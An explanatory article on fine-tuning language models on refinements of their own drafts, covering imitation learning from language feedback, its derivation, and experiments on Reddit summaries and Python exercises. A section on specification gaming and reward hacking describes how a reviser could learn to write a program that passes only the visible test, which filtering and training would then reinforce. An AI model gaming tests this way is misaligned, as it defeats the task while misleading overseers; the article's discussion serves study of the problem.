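# Fine-tuning language models on refinements from human, external and self-generated feedback

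## What it means to train a model on refinements

Fine-tuning on refinements trains a language model on improved versions of its own answers. The model writes a draft, and a person, a tool such as a test suite, another model or the same model gives feedback on it. A reviser then uses the draft and the feedback to write a better version, called the refinement. Trainers fine-tune the model to produce the better version on its first attempt. The best-known procedure of this kind, imitation learning from language feedback (ILF), dates from 2023.

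A small Python program shows every step. *Improving Code Generation by Training with Natural Language Feedback* (Chen, Scheurer and colleagues, 2023) uses Mostly Basic Python Problems (MBPP), a collection of 974 beginners' exercises. One exercise asks for a function that adds the three lowest positive numbers in a list, and gives 37 as the answer for the sample list 10, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 7. The draft program sorts the list and adds the first three entries. This gives the correct answer for the sample only because the sample contains no zero or negative numbers. For the list −5, 0, 3, 4, 8, the draft returns −2 instead of 15.

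A human commented that this draft adds the three smallest numbers instead of the three smallest positive ones, and that it "needs to disregard negatives and 0". The reviser reads the task, the draft and the comment. Its refinement is the same program with one new line at the top, `lst = [x for x in lst if x > 0]`, which removes zeros and negative numbers before sorting.

The resulting training pair has the task description as its input and the corrected program as its target, and it leaves out both the draft and the comment. Chen and colleagues print the example to show what a reviser reads, but they built their final model's training data in this same format. The commenter's knowledge appears only as an extra line in the target. The hope is that a model trained on enough such pairs will account for negative numbers in a new exercise without a comment pointing them out.

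### The machinery

A language model takes some text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. It writes by picking a token, appending it to the text and repeating. The probability of a whole answer y to a prompt x, written π(y | x), is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. These probabilities depend on the model's weights, adjustable numbers of which the model in the example has 6.1 billion. Pretraining sets the weights by training the model to predict enormous amounts of text, and fine-tuning is any training after that.

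In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the trainers supply a target answer y* and adjust the weights to lower −log π(y* | x), which makes the target more probable. A target token to which the model already gives a probability of 0.99 adds 0.01 to this loss, while a token at 0.01 adds 4.6, so nearly all of the training signal comes from tokens to which the model gave a low probability. Standard SFT uses demonstrations as targets, meaning good answers that somebody wrote from scratch.

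Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) needs no target answer. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes three steps: train a model that can follow a user's questions, collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them, then optimise the language model by sampling answers and rating them with the reward model. The reward model is usually a language model that outputs a single number r(x, y) for a prompt x and an answer y. People see two answers to the same prompt and pick one. Fitting pushes the number for the chosen answer y above the number for the rejected answer y′, typically by minimising −log σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)), where σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. RLHF uses a reward model to reduce cost. As *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains, it replaces people who would otherwise have to rate answers throughout training.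 RLHF is now one component among several. Lambert lists it alongside SFT and a newer kind of reinforcement learning in which the reward comes from something checkable, such as whether a program passes its tests.

KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution lies from another. For distributions p and q over the same answers, it is the sum of p(y) · log(p(y)/q(y)), which is zero if the two agree and grows as q gives less probability to answers that p makes likely. The order of the distributions matters, so if p splits 90 to 10 between two answers and q splits 50 to 50, the divergence from p to q is 0.37 and from q to p it is 0.51. RLHF commonly uses KL divergence as a penalty on drifting away from the starting model. ILF uses it as the training objective. *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale* (Scheurer, Campos and colleagues, 2023) defines an ideal distribution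 that gives better answers more probability, and ILF trains the model to come closer to it.

### Four kinds of training signal

Trainers could have used the three-lowest-numbers exercise in four different ways.

| Signal | What it would be here | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | A correct program by someone who never saw the draft | Any connection with the model's own mistake |
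| Comparison | The corrected program is better than the draft | The reason, and the size of the difference |
| Scalar score | 0 for the draft, if one of the tests has a negative number in it | The place of the fault, and the cure |
| Refinement | The draft with one line added | The comment, and any explicit mention of a fault |

A comparison carries at most one bit of information. *Imitation Learning from Language Feedback*, an essay by the team behind the two 2023 papers, gives the example of a game in which the preferred attempt both reached the goal and ran to the right. The comparison doesn't show which of the two the person liked, and a reward model can only learn this from many more pairs in which the two features don't occur together. Similarly, somebody who prefers the corrected program here might simply like longer programs.

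Scores have a different weakness. *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* (2025) describes reinforcement learning as raising the weight of responses that got good feedback and lowering the weight of those that got bad feedback. It therefore needs some good responses to begin with. Chen and colleagues sought comments only on the 321 of 974 exercises where the model had failed in all 30 attempts. Every attempt on those exercises scores zero, so there is nothing to reinforce. A refinement supplies a working answer that the model's own sampling did not reach, which is probably the best argument for refinements over bare scores.

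*Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees* (2025) shows that learning from language can, in certain environments, be exponentially more efficient than learning from reward alone. For example, suppose a lock has twenty switches and only one setting opens it. If the only feedback is whether the lock opened, the search may take 2²⁰ tries, about a million. If the feedback lists the switches in the wrong position, the second try succeeds. Few real comments are that good, though. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026), which concerns training robots as well as reward models, contrasts comparisons, which are easy to give but carry little information, with language, which is rich but often too vague to specify the desired behaviour. Language feedback also takes time to write. The annotators whom Chen and colleagues hired spent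 an average of 27 minutes per sample writing both a comment and a corrected program.

Training on refinements uses the same training step as training on demonstrations, but the target text differs. *Learning from Natural Language Feedback* (Chen, Scheurer and colleagues, 2024), the journal version that merges the work on programs and on summaries, states that its objective amounts to supervised learning on the best refinements, and that feedback just makes those easier to get. The reviser learned from corrections by annotators who were told to edit the MBPP drafts as little as possible, so a refinement of this sort repeats most of the draft. The model already assigns high probability to the repeated tokens, so they add little to the loss, and training mainly pushes the model towards the fix. A demonstration written by someone else may use different variable names and a different algorithm,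 and SFT pushes the model towards those as well.

### A definition and its hard cases

A method trains a model on refinements if it has these three parts:

1. a draft y₀ that the model produced in answer to a prompt x;
2. information f about that particular draft, which the reviser uses to arrive at a better version y₁;
3. a weight update that makes the better version more probable given the prompt alone, that is, one that raises π(y₁ | x).

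It doesn't matter who does the revising. If an annotator copies the faulty program and repairs it, the result is a refinement, whereas the reference solution that comes with the MBPP exercise is a demonstration, even if the two programs are similar. The information used to revise the program can be a sentence, an error message or a low score.

Revising at answer time does not count as training on refinements, because the model is not trained. A coding agent that runs the tests, reads the error message and patches its program has a draft, feedback and a better version, but its weights stay the same. Tayal, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of methods that use language as feedback, make the same distinction between feedback that redirects a single episode and feedback that permanently changes the model. The distinction depends on how the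 feedback is used. If the agent's developers save the patched programs and fine-tune the model on them as answers to the original tasks, the method counts.

Expert iteration, as McKee-Reid, Sträter and colleagues (2024) describe it in *Honesty to Subterfuge*, samples answers to many prompts, keeps those above a reward threshold and runs SFT on them. This is not training on refinements, because the answers are sampled independently and the score is used only to select among finished ones. *Honesty to Subterfuge* also tests a variant in which the model sees the score of its failed attempt, reflects on it and tries again, up to five attempts in all, and the attempt that passes goes into the training set. Any passing attempt after the first is a refinement. The filter and the loss are the same in both versions, but the distinction matters because retrying after a failure produced strategies that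 did not appear in 10,000 independent samples from one of the models. ILF also samples several candidates and keeps the best, but these count as refinements because the model sees the draft and the comment when it generates each one.

Fine-tuning only the reviser is a component of training on refinements, not an instance of it. *Learning to Refine with Fine-Grained Natural Language Feedback* (2024) does roughly this by fine-tuning one small model to write critiques and another to revise drafts using them, on examples from the larger model GPT-4. The update raises π(y₁ | x, y₀, f), the probability of the refinement given the prompt, the draft and the critique. The first answer doesn't improve, so every new prompt still needs a draft, a critique and a revision. Training that leaves the critique in the input is also only a component. Tayal and colleagues report that early work on refinements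 dropped the critique, and that a later method named ALT kept it so that the model could learn how a criticism maps to a correction. They warn that a model trained this way may follow a wrong critique as readily as a right one.

Training a model to write critiques doesn't count as training on refinements either, because the target is a judgement on the draft rather than a better version of it. *Teaching Large Reasoning Models Effective Reflection* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2026) had models criticise their own solutions to mathematics problems, then fine-tuned them on the critiques that proved correct. The data contained no question-and-answer pairs, but the models' answers still improved. A model with 7 billion weights went from 55.6% to 60.2% on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, and from 39.4% to 45.4% on the 2025 AIME. The same amount of training on its own correct solutions brought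 it only to 57.9% and 40.2%. Excluding critiques is a little artificial here, because a long critique that works out why a solution fails may well contain much of a correct one. But the definition has to depend on what the trainers put in the target, or any training that happens to improve answers would qualify.

The last case is a self-teacher. The trainers run the same model with and without the feedback in its input, and train it to reduce the KL divergence between the two sets of token probabilities. This still counts as training on refinements, even though no refined text is ever sampled, because the model with feedback assigns a probability to every possible refinement, and the update moves the model without feedback towards that whole distribution rather than towards a single sample. Chen and colleagues could run each refinement against the tests and discard the failures before training,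 but this method has no such step because its refinements exist only as probabilities.

### Specification gaming and reward hacking

Specification gaming is meeting a stated goal in a way that defeats its purpose. For example, a child told to clear the bedroom floor might push the toys under the bed, which clears the floor but leaves the room no tidier. Reward hacking is the case in which the thing exploited is a score used for training or judging. The child would be reward hacking if the parent gave out a sticker whenever the floor looked clear, and the child learned from the stickers to use the bed every time. McKee-Reid and colleagues, like many writers, treat the two terms as synonyms. Their standard example is an agent in a boat-racing game that kept collecting the rewards at the checkpoints and never finished the race.

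The narrower sense of reward hacking is useful here because training on refinements usually involves a score at one specific step, when an evaluator decides which refinements to keep. Chen and colleagues had three tests for each exercise and showed only one of them in the task description. If they had relied on the visible test alone, the original draft would have passed despite its fault, and so would a program that returns 37 for any list. A reviser that had learned what the evaluator checks could write that program, the filter would keep it, and SFT would then teach the model to produce it on the first attempt.

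## How imitation learning from language feedback works

ILF turns written comments into ordinary fine-tuning data. Scheurer and colleagues set it out as a loop that needs a language model, a reviser, an evaluator and a fresh batch of prompts for each round. In their main experiment the prompts were posts from the website Reddit, and the answers were summaries of at most 48 tokens. One round goes like this:

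1. Take a prompt x and sample a draft y₀ from the model.
2. A person reads both and writes a comment f. For the summaries, annotators named the single most important shortcoming in whatever words they liked.
3. Give the reviser the prompt, the draft and the comment, and sample N refinements. N was 5 for the summaries.
4. The evaluator scores each refinement.
5. Add the prompt and the top-scoring refinement to the dataset, and drop everything else.
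6. When the batch is finished, run SFT on the dataset. The next round takes its drafts from the new model.

The experiment departed from the loop by taking the first-round drafts from a closely related model instead of the one being trained. The researchers used text-davinci-001, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 tuned to follow instructions, to write the drafts, revise them and score the results. OpenAI's interface did not allow fine-tuning of that model, so they trained plain GPT-3 instead. The main results come from a single round, and a small trial of two and three rounds gave mixed results.

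### Deriving the objective

Let R(x, y) measure the quality of an answer y to a prompt x. ILF starts from an ideal distribution over answers,

p*(y | x) = exp(βR(x, y)) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is the sum of exp(βR(x, y)) over all possible answers and makes the probabilities add up to 1. The number β sets how strongly the distribution favours quality. At β = 0 every string of tokens is equally likely, and as β grows the probability concentrates on the best answers. The aim is to minimise the KL divergence from p* to the model π, averaged over prompts:

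KL(p*, π) = Σ p*(y | x) log p*(y | x) − Σ p*(y | x) log π(y | x).

The model's weights do not appear in the first sum, so training can only affect the second. With its minus sign, the second sum is the SFT loss, −log π(y | x), averaged over answers drawn from p*. If we had samples from p*, plain SFT on them would be all the training needed.

Nobody can. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are more than 10²²⁵ texts of 48 tokens, and Z(x) requires a score for every one. ILF falls back on importance sampling, which estimates an average over one distribution from samples of another. A pollster whose sample contains twice the proper number of pensioners does much the same by counting each pensioner as half a person. Here the samples come from a proposal distribution q, and each sample gets the weight p*/q:

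Σ p* log π = Σ q · (p*/q) · log π.

The proposal in ILF is the chain of draft, comment and refinement. Writing ρ for the reviser's probabilities and p(f | x, y₀) for the chance that an annotator writes the comment f,

q(y₁ | x) = Σ π(y₀ | x) · p(f | x, y₀) · ρ(y₁ | x, y₀, f),

with the sum running over all drafts and comments. Nobody has to compute this sum, because steps 1 to 3 of the loop produce a sample from q.

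Importance sampling only works well if q often produces the answers that p* favours. The model alone is a poor proposal on hard prompts, because weighting its samples cannot help if none of them is good. The comment comes from somebody who can judge quality, so it moves q towards p*.

Mathematically, the comment's main role is to guide the generation of refinements. It can also help the evaluator choose among them, but the loss treats every token of the refinement alike, whichever words the comment was about. *Text2Grad*, a later method, matches each phrase of a critique to the text it concerns, turns the matches into rewards for those tokens, and trains with reinforcement learning.

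### Three approximations

The weights p*/q cannot be computed, because q includes the probability that a person would write a given comment. Scheurer and colleagues therefore assume that q is the same for all the sampled refinements, arguing that good human feedback makes them all equally good. In the journal version, Chen and colleagues say only that q is "relatively constant". The justification is weak, because q measures how likely the chain is to produce a refinement, not how good the refinement is. q also varies greatly with length. If a reviser gives every token a probability of one half, a particular 40-token summary is about a thousand times less likely than a particular 30-token one.

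Because the weights leave out q and are proportional to exp(βR), the weighted samples represent the distribution q · exp(βR), and the reviser's habits survive in the training data. Suppose the reviser writes one of two equally good refinements nine times as often as the other. Under ILF, the model learns that nine-to-one split, which the correct weights would even out. Keeping the reviser's habits is harmful if one of them is bad and the evaluator misses it. Otherwise it may well be an advantage, since the correct weights would give most of the influence to the least likely refinement, which is often an odd one.

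Chen and colleagues define R for summaries as the probability that y₁ is a high-quality summary of x. They then let this probability also depend on the draft and the comment, which is harmless if these add no information about quality once the prompt and the refinement are known. (The paper states the assumption the other way round, with quality independent of the refinement given the draft and comment, which would make selecting between refinements pointless.) Their next step is riskier, because they estimate the probability by asking a model whether the refinement incorporates the comment, not whether it is a high-quality summary.

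The substitution fails if the comment is wrong or incomplete, or if the refinement fixes one fault but adds another. Incomplete comments were apparently rare, since annotators reported that their comment covered every important shortcoming in 92% of the training samples. New faults are harder to rule out. For example, if the comment is that a summary omits the writer's age, a refinement that adds the age but also invents a divorce still deserves a "yes".

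With a finite β, the model would train on all the refinements, each with its own weight. Scheurer and colleagues let β go to infinity, which leaves only the best one. Suppose an evaluator gives five refinements scores (R) of 0.9, 0.7, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.2. Each refinement's weight is exp(βR) divided by the sum of exp(βR) over all five, so as β grows, the weight of the refinement scored 0.9 approaches 1 and the other weights approach 0.

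| Score | Weight at β = 1 | Weight at β = 20 | Weight as β → ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.27 | 0.98 | 1 |
| 0.7 | 0.22 | 0.02 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.18 | 0.0003 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.18 | 0.0003 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.14 | 0.0000008 | 0 |

At β = 1, the evaluator's scores have little effect on the weights. Scores lie between 0 and 1, so no refinement can have more than 2.7 times the weight of another, and the worst of the five still gets 14%. At β = 20, the model effectively trains on one refinement. The effective sample size, which is one divided by the sum of the squared weights, falls from 4.7 at β = 1 to 1.04 at β = 20.

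A high β also magnifies large scoring errors. If the evaluator mistakenly gives the last refinement 1.0 instead of 0.2, its weight rises from 0.14 to 0.26 at β = 1, but from less than one in a million to 0.88 at β = 20. As β approaches infinity, the bad refinement becomes the only target. Errors too small to change which refinement ranks first have no effect in this limit, so choosing the top one is fairly safe when its score is much higher than the others.

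Scheurer and colleagues argue that ILF, unlike reinforcement learning, gives a diverse set of good answers. This argument weakens as β grows, because p* shrinks to the single best-scoring answer, or to several if they tie. In practice, the small number of candidates does more to preserve diversity. Keeping the best of N samples shifts their distribution by a KL divergence of log N − (N − 1)/N. This is 3.17 for N = 64, as Scheurer and colleagues calculate, but only 0.81 for N = 5, so the chosen refinements still look much like the reviser's ordinary output.

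### Two selectors

For summaries, text-davinci-001 received the post, the draft, the feedback and the refinement, followed by a question about whether the refinement incorporated the feedback. The score was the probability of "Yes" as the next token, divided by the combined probability of "Yes" and "No". Such scores depend on the wording of the prompt, so a co-author who had not yet worked on the project wrote five versions of it, and the selector used the average of the five scores.

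Scheurer and colleagues then had people rank the refinements and counted how often each selector's choice beat a random one, where 50% is chance. The average of the five prompts won 56.0% of the time, with a standard error of 3.0 points, while choosing the longest refinement won 65.0%. Length probably did well because 77% of the comments were about coverage, and adding missing information makes a refinement longer. The researchers set length aside as a heuristic specific to this task, which is reasonable, but the comparison suggests that the yes/no question was a weak guide to quality. It was a somewhat better guide to whether a refinement addressed the comment. The selected refinements dealt with the comment's most important point 57.4% of the time, against 49.6% for random ones.

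For programs, Chen and colleagues set R to 1 if a program passes all three of the exercise's tests and to 0 otherwise. The tests check the program itself, so this version does not need to judge quality by whether the program used the comment, although three tests can still miss a fault. The limit β → ∞ also has a milder effect here. It removes only the failing programs, because all passing programs have R = 1 and share the weight equally. Chen and colleagues picked one passing program per exercise at random.

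However, a refinement can pass the tests without using the comment, because the model may solve the exercise another way. Chen and colleagues checked for this by giving the model unrelated comments, and it repaired far fewer programs.

In the code version, only failed drafts receive comments, whereas the summary version assumes that every draft can be improved. Annotators chose failed programs that looked easy to correct, so the chosen drafts were not a random sample of the model's mistakes.

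The reviser also differs. The model was poor at using comments when only prompted, so Chen and colleagues fine-tuned a separate copy of it on the annotators' comments and corrections for 44 exercises. This copy revised failed drafts for another 128 exercises and produced a passing program for 78 of them. The researchers then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the original model on those 78 programs. A trained reviser is not essential, and in the journal version they also tried prompting GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 as revisers.

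### ILF as Bayesian inference

Bayesian inference multiplies the prior probability of each option by the probability of the evidence given that option, then rescales the results to add up to 1. In ILF, the prior is the model's distribution over answers before fine-tuning, and the evidence is that the answer is good. The result, called the posterior, is the distribution of the model's answers given that they are good.

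Suppose that, for the exercise on the three lowest positive numbers, the model has a 0.1 probability of writing a program that removes negative numbers and a 0.9 probability of writing one that doesn't. A judge would call the first program good with probability 0.9 and the second with probability 0.1. Multiplying the two probabilities for each program gives 0.09 in both cases, so each has a posterior probability of 0.5.

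Scheurer and colleagues derive ILF this way in an appendix. They introduce a variable I that equals 1 if an answer is good, and set out to maximise the log of the probability that the model's answer is good. This again involves a sum over all answers, so they work with a lower bound,

F = Σ q(y | x) · log [π(y | x) · p(I = 1 | x, y) / q(y | x)],

and raise it by alternating two steps, a procedure known as expectation–maximisation. The first step holds the model fixed and moves q towards the posterior, which ILF does approximately by collecting comments, generating refinements and favouring those with high scores. The second step holds q fixed. The only part of F that still depends on the weights is then Σ q log π, and raising it is SFT on the refinements.

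This interpretation fits a single round better than several. Each new round uses the last posterior as its prior and applies the same standard again. In the example, the correct program's probability would rise from 0.1 to 0.5, then to 0.9 and 0.99. With exact updates, k rounds at a given β are equivalent to one round at kβ, so enough rounds would put all the probability on whatever the evaluator rates highest.

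### The link to reinforcement learning with a KL penalty

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, had already found the same structure in RLHF. If training maximises the average reward alone, the optimal model always gives the single highest-scoring answer, and this holds even for a perfect reward. RLHF avoids this collapse by maximising

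E[r(x, y)] − τ · KL(π, π₀),

where the average E is over the model's own answers, π₀ is the starting model and τ is the strength of the penalty. Now define π*(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/τ) / Z(x), with Z(x) again making the probabilities add up to 1. Writing out KL(π, π*) and rearranging shows that the objective equals

τ log Z(x) − τ · KL(π, π*).

Training cannot change Z(x), so maximising the objective means bringing the model as close as possible to π*. That distribution is a Bayesian posterior with the starting model as its prior and exp(r/τ) as the evidence. (Korbak and colleagues write β for τ, which makes their β the inverse of the one in exp(βR).)

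In *Agentic Monte Carlo*, Hwang, Suri and colleagues (2026) use this equivalence to avoid training the language model. They sample several attempts at a task from a model whose parameters they cannot access, and repeatedly drop or copy attempts according to importance weights. Their proposal distribution is π₀, which is also a factor in the target, so it cancels out of the importance weights. ILF's original derivation has no such cancellation and has to assume that q is constant. But if q is left out of the importance weights, ILF's target is q · exp(βR), which has the same form as π*, with the whole draft-comment-refinement chain in place of the starting model.

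ILF and reinforcement learning still differ in the direction of the KL divergence they minimise. ILF minimises KL(target, model), which penalises the model for giving low probability to answers that the target makes likely. Reinforcement learning minimises KL(model, target), which penalises the model for giving high probability to answers that the target makes unlikely. If the target has two separate clusters of good answers and the model cannot match both, ILF tends to spread the model's probability over the two, while reinforcement learning tends to concentrate it on one. This difference applies when the target has some spread, and taking β to infinity removes much of that spread.

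ILF also has no explicit penalty for moving away from the starting model. Scheurer and colleagues trained for only one pass over the data because further passes caused overfitting, but the model still moved further from its starting point when trained on refinements than on human-written summaries. The missing penalty may matter less than the theory suggests. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) notes that the Bayesian equivalence describes training as it converges, and that in practice an explicit penalty often gives much the same result as stopping early at a chosen KL divergence. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge other gaps in their account, including that it gives little guidance on choosing training settings.

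Their account usefully separates two kinds of failure, choosing the wrong target and approximating the target badly. Sampling only five candidates makes the approximation worse, and sampling more would improve it. But asking whether a refinement incorporates the comment can make the target wrong, because a refinement can incorporate the comment and still be a bad answer. More candidates then give the evaluator more chances to pick such a refinement.

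## Refinements made from human feedback

### Summaries of Reddit posts

In the first experiment of this kind, *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (Scheurer, Campos and colleagues, 2022), the researchers wrote comments on 100 model-written summaries of Reddit posts. A version of GPT-3 with 175 billion weights, tuned to follow instructions, used each comment to produce 20 refinements of the summary. The researchers kept the refinement whose meaning was closest to the comment, as measured by an embedding model, which turns similar texts into similar lists of numbers. They then fine-tuned plain GPT-3 on the 100 chosen refinements. On 100 new posts, judges preferred this model's summaries to those written by the posts' own authors 51% of the time, with a standard error of 5 points. The figure was 44% for plain GPT-3 fine-tuned on the original summaries.

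Scheurer and colleagues ran a larger version of the experiment in 2023 and did not reproduce the apparent human-level summarising from 100 comments. They used 5,000 training posts, 698 test posts and 31 paid annotators. A model trained on 100 refinements beat human summaries only 19.6% of the time, the same rate as a model trained on 100 drafts. The model that wrote the drafts, text-davinci-001, did slightly better at 22.5%.

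Part of the drop came from comparing the refinements with better summaries. The annotators wrote new summaries for the comparison, and people preferred these to the Reddit users' own 72% of the time. This does not explain why people no longer preferred refinements to drafts, which Scheurer and colleagues suspect was due to the comments. In 2022 the researchers had written comments that told the model what to include, and had judged the results themselves. The paid annotators wrote more varied comments, and the refinements that the embedding method picked using those comments were no better than ones picked at random. The 2023 study therefore replaced that method with the yes/no question to text-davinci-001.

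The main results with 5,000 training examples come from two separate rounds of human ranking. The table shows how often judges preferred each method's summary to an annotator's, as a percentage with standard errors. Ties count as half.

| Method | First ranking | Second ranking |
|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-001, no further training | 22.5 ± 1.6 | not included |
| SFT on drafts | 27.3 ± 1.7 | not included |
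| SFT on human summaries | 28.9 ± 1.7 | 35.4 ± 1.8 |
| ILF | 31.3 ± 1.7 | 36.0 ± 1.8 |
| text-davinci-001 with best-of-64 | highest | 45.1 ± 1.9 |
| ILF with best-of-64 | not included | 50.8 ± 1.9 |

ILF leads SFT on human summaries by 2.4 points in the first ranking. Each score has a standard error of 1.7 points. If these errors are independent, the standard error of the difference is also 2.4 points, and chance alone would produce a lead this large about one time in six. The true error may be somewhat smaller because the judges ranked summaries of the same posts. But the lead was only 0.6 points in the second ranking, which used the same summaries from these two models, and ILF's score rose by 4.7 points between the rankings. A tie is therefore a safer reading than Scheurer and colleagues' conclusion that ILF outperforms SFT on human summaries. ILF's 4.0-point lead over SFT on drafts is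 suggestive, at 1.7 standard errors, and its 8.8-point lead over text-davinci-001 is solid.

A tie is still surprising, because the annotators' summaries were much better than the refinements used in training. The annotators' summaries beat the drafts 83.2% of the time, compared with 69.1% for the refinements. The researchers also chose training settings to suit the human summaries, so the comparison did not favour ILF.

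The claim of human-level summarisation rests on the 50.8% in the last row. Best-of-64 means sampling 64 summaries for each post and keeping the one that a reward model scores highest. The reward model had 13 billion weights and learned from the annotators' comparisons between pairs of summaries. Without ILF, best-of-64 took text-davinci-001 to 45.1%. ILF seems to add something, since the 5.7-point gap is about two standard errors. But the researchers did not try best-of-64 with the model trained on human summaries, so the experiment can't show that refinements were a better starting point than demonstrations.

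### How much the comments contributed

Scheurer and colleagues also had people compare the refinements themselves with the drafts. The refinements won 59.4% of the time when the reviser was told only to improve the draft, 63.9% when it also received the comment, and 69.1% when it received the comment and one of five candidates was selected, all with standard errors of about 2 points. About half of the final 19 points above 50% came from asking for a second attempt, a quarter from the comment and a quarter from selection.

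The comment had a larger effect on whether the refinement fixed the annotator's main complaint. Refinements made with the comment fixed it about half the time, compared with 30.8% for those made without it. Even the chosen refinements failed to fix it in more than 40% of cases. Summaries that people wrote from scratch dealt with it 74.0% of the time.

The weakest part of the method was the model that revised the text. In a simple test, the researchers gave GPT-3 models of several sizes a sentence containing up to ten insults and told them to remove up to three specific ones and change nothing else. The model with 175 billion parameters got the sentence exactly right 38.5% of the time, compared with 8.2% for the one with 6.7 billion and less than 2% for the smaller ones. Tuning the models to follow instructions did not help. In 2022 and 2023, then, only the largest models could use written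 feedback without special training, and they did so unreliably.

More rounds of feedback might have helped, but the evidence is weak. Scheurer and colleagues compared three rounds of 100 refinements each with a single round of 300. A model trained on the three rounds in sequence won 50.9% of the time, no better than chance. A fresh copy of GPT-3 trained on all three batches together won 55.6%, with a standard error of 1.9 points. The researchers suggest that the first model forgot earlier batches as it learned later ones, but they could not explain why a fresh copy trained on two batches together won only 48.9%.

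Comments were also slow to write. Annotators took an average of 61.5 seconds to compare two summaries, 182.5 seconds to write a comment and 195.5 seconds to write an ideal summary. Writing a comment instead of a summary saved only 13 seconds, or 7%, so the usual argument for comments, that criticising is easier than doing, hardly applies to texts of at most 48 tokens.

On these figures, comparisons look like the better use of annotators' time. At the average speeds, 5,000 comparisons take about 85 hours and 5,000 comments about 250 hours, yet the reward model trained on comparisons gave the larger improvement. However, using the reward model requires 64 samples for every answer, whereas a model trained with ILF needs only one.

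### Python programs

Chen and colleagues' study of programs found larger gains from much less data. They report pass@1, the chance that a single program from the model passes all of an exercise's tests, and pass@10, the chance that at least one of ten does. For each of 100 test exercises, they sampled 30 programs and counted the number c that passed. They estimated pass@k as one minus the chance that k programs drawn from the 30 all fail, or 1 − C(30 − c, k)/C(30, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. If 3 of the 30 programs pass, pass@1 is 10% and pass@10 is 72%.

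The model was CodeGen-Mono, which has 6.1 billion parameters. In every row of the table except the first, the training programs came from the dataset's training exercises and the test exercises were new.

| Training programs | Source of comments | pass@1 | pass@10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | none | 26% | 59% |
| Reference solutions from the dataset | none | 22% | 63% |
| Corrections written by annotators | annotators | 33% | 68% |
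| Refinements by the trained reviser (ILF) | annotators | 36% | 68% |
| Refinements by InstructGPT, one example in its prompt | InstructGPT | 19% | 55% |
| Refinements by InstructGPT, two examples in its prompt | InstructGPT | 25% | 59% |

Fine-tuning on 78 refinements raised pass@1 from 26% to 36%. The published table has no standard errors, but with 100 exercises the standard error on a rate of 36% is at most √(0.36 × 0.64/100), or 4.8 points. The 3-point difference between the reviser's programs and the annotators' corrections therefore means little. The 14-point lead over the reference solutions is stronger evidence, because those are also correct programs for the same exercises. Chen and colleagues think refinements are easier to learn from because they are closer to what the model would write itself.

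To test whether CodeGen-Mono used the comments, the researchers shuffled them among the exercises. The model had not yet been trained to revise programs and had only an example in its prompt. Its pass@10 on previously unsolved exercises was 13.8% with the right comments and 4.0% with comments about other programs. The model used the comments, but not well, since its pass@1 was only 2.0% even with the right ones.

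On a separate set of unsolved exercises, fine-tuning on 44 human corrections raised the reviser's pass@1 to 19% and its pass@10 to 47%. This big improvement from so few examples shows that the size threshold in the summary study applied to prompted models rather than trained ones. The reviser still had trouble with complicated comments, and its refinements passed less often when a comment mentioned more bugs.

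Chen and colleagues paid $23 for each comment and its corrected program. They count 122 comments as used for the final model, 44 to train the reviser and 78 for the refinements. But they needed comments on 128 exercises to get those 78 refinements, so the true number is 172, which comes to about $50 per program in the final training set. Skipping the corrected programs for the 128 exercises, which the researchers collected mainly for comparison, could lower the cost.

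### Why human comments beat InstructGPT's

Replacing the human comments with comments from InstructGPT (here OpenAI's text-davinci-002) removed the whole benefit, as the last two rows of the table show. Chen and colleagues tried InstructGPT's comments on up to 200 exercises, but the additional comments helped only modestly and the results never matched those from human comments.

To find out why, they read 50 comments from each source. The human comments addressed 1.8 bugs on average and InstructGPT's addressed 1.1. Of InstructGPT's comments, 14% said that a failing program needed no changes and 8% were unrelated to the problem. None of the human comments had either fault. Across the full dataset, the human comments were also longer, at 69 words compared with 24.

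One exercise is to write a function that appends to each tuple (a fixed list of values) the number of times it occurs, so that (2, 7) occurring twice becomes (2, 7, 2). The model's program put the tuple inside another tuple, giving ((2, 7), 2). The annotator explained that the program needed to unpack the tuple first and could do so with an asterisk. InstructGPT generated incorrect feedback, which was that the function "works as intended".

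The instructions to annotators probably helped. Each comment had to describe what was wrong and how to fix it, in one to four sentences and without whole lines of code. The researchers also checked the human comments by hand. They kept a comment only if it was correct and the annotator's own correction passed the tests and changed less than about half of the program. They did not check InstructGPT's comments this way.

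Another weakness of the comparison is that it changed two things at once. InstructGPT wrote both the comments and the refinements in its rows, while the human comments went to a reviser trained on human corrections. InstructGPT's refinements were often correct even when its comments were wrong, so bad comments may not be the only reason training on the refinements helped so little. The style of the programs could also matter. A cleaner test would have given both sets of comments to the same reviser. Chen and colleagues expected the gap between human and model feedback to narrow as models improved.

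### Learning from users' edits

Users of writing assistants and coding tools often correct the output themselves. The corrected text is a refinement that costs the developer nothing, and the user is both critic and reviser. Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026) point out in *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* that one edit supplies three kinds of training signal. Suppose an assistant drafts an email y in response to a request x, and the user changes it to y′ before sending it.

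- The edited email is a target for SFT, which raises π(y′ | x).
- The two emails form a preference pair, on the assumption that the user likes y′ better than y.
- The amount of editing is a cost, which reinforcement learning can try to reduce. Misra and colleagues measure it as the smallest number of words to insert, delete or replace, divided by the length of the draft.

For the preference pairs they use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the language model on pairs without a separate reward model. Its loss is

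−log σ(τ log[π(y′ | x)/π₀(y′ | x)] − τ log[π(y | x)/π₀(y | x)]),

where π₀ is the starting model. The loss falls as the edited email gains probability relative to the draft.

The theory compares the three signals by how close each can bring the model to an ideal distribution π*. π* is the optimum of RLHF with a KL penalty of strength τ and reward −c(x, y), where c(x, y) is an answer's average edit cost.

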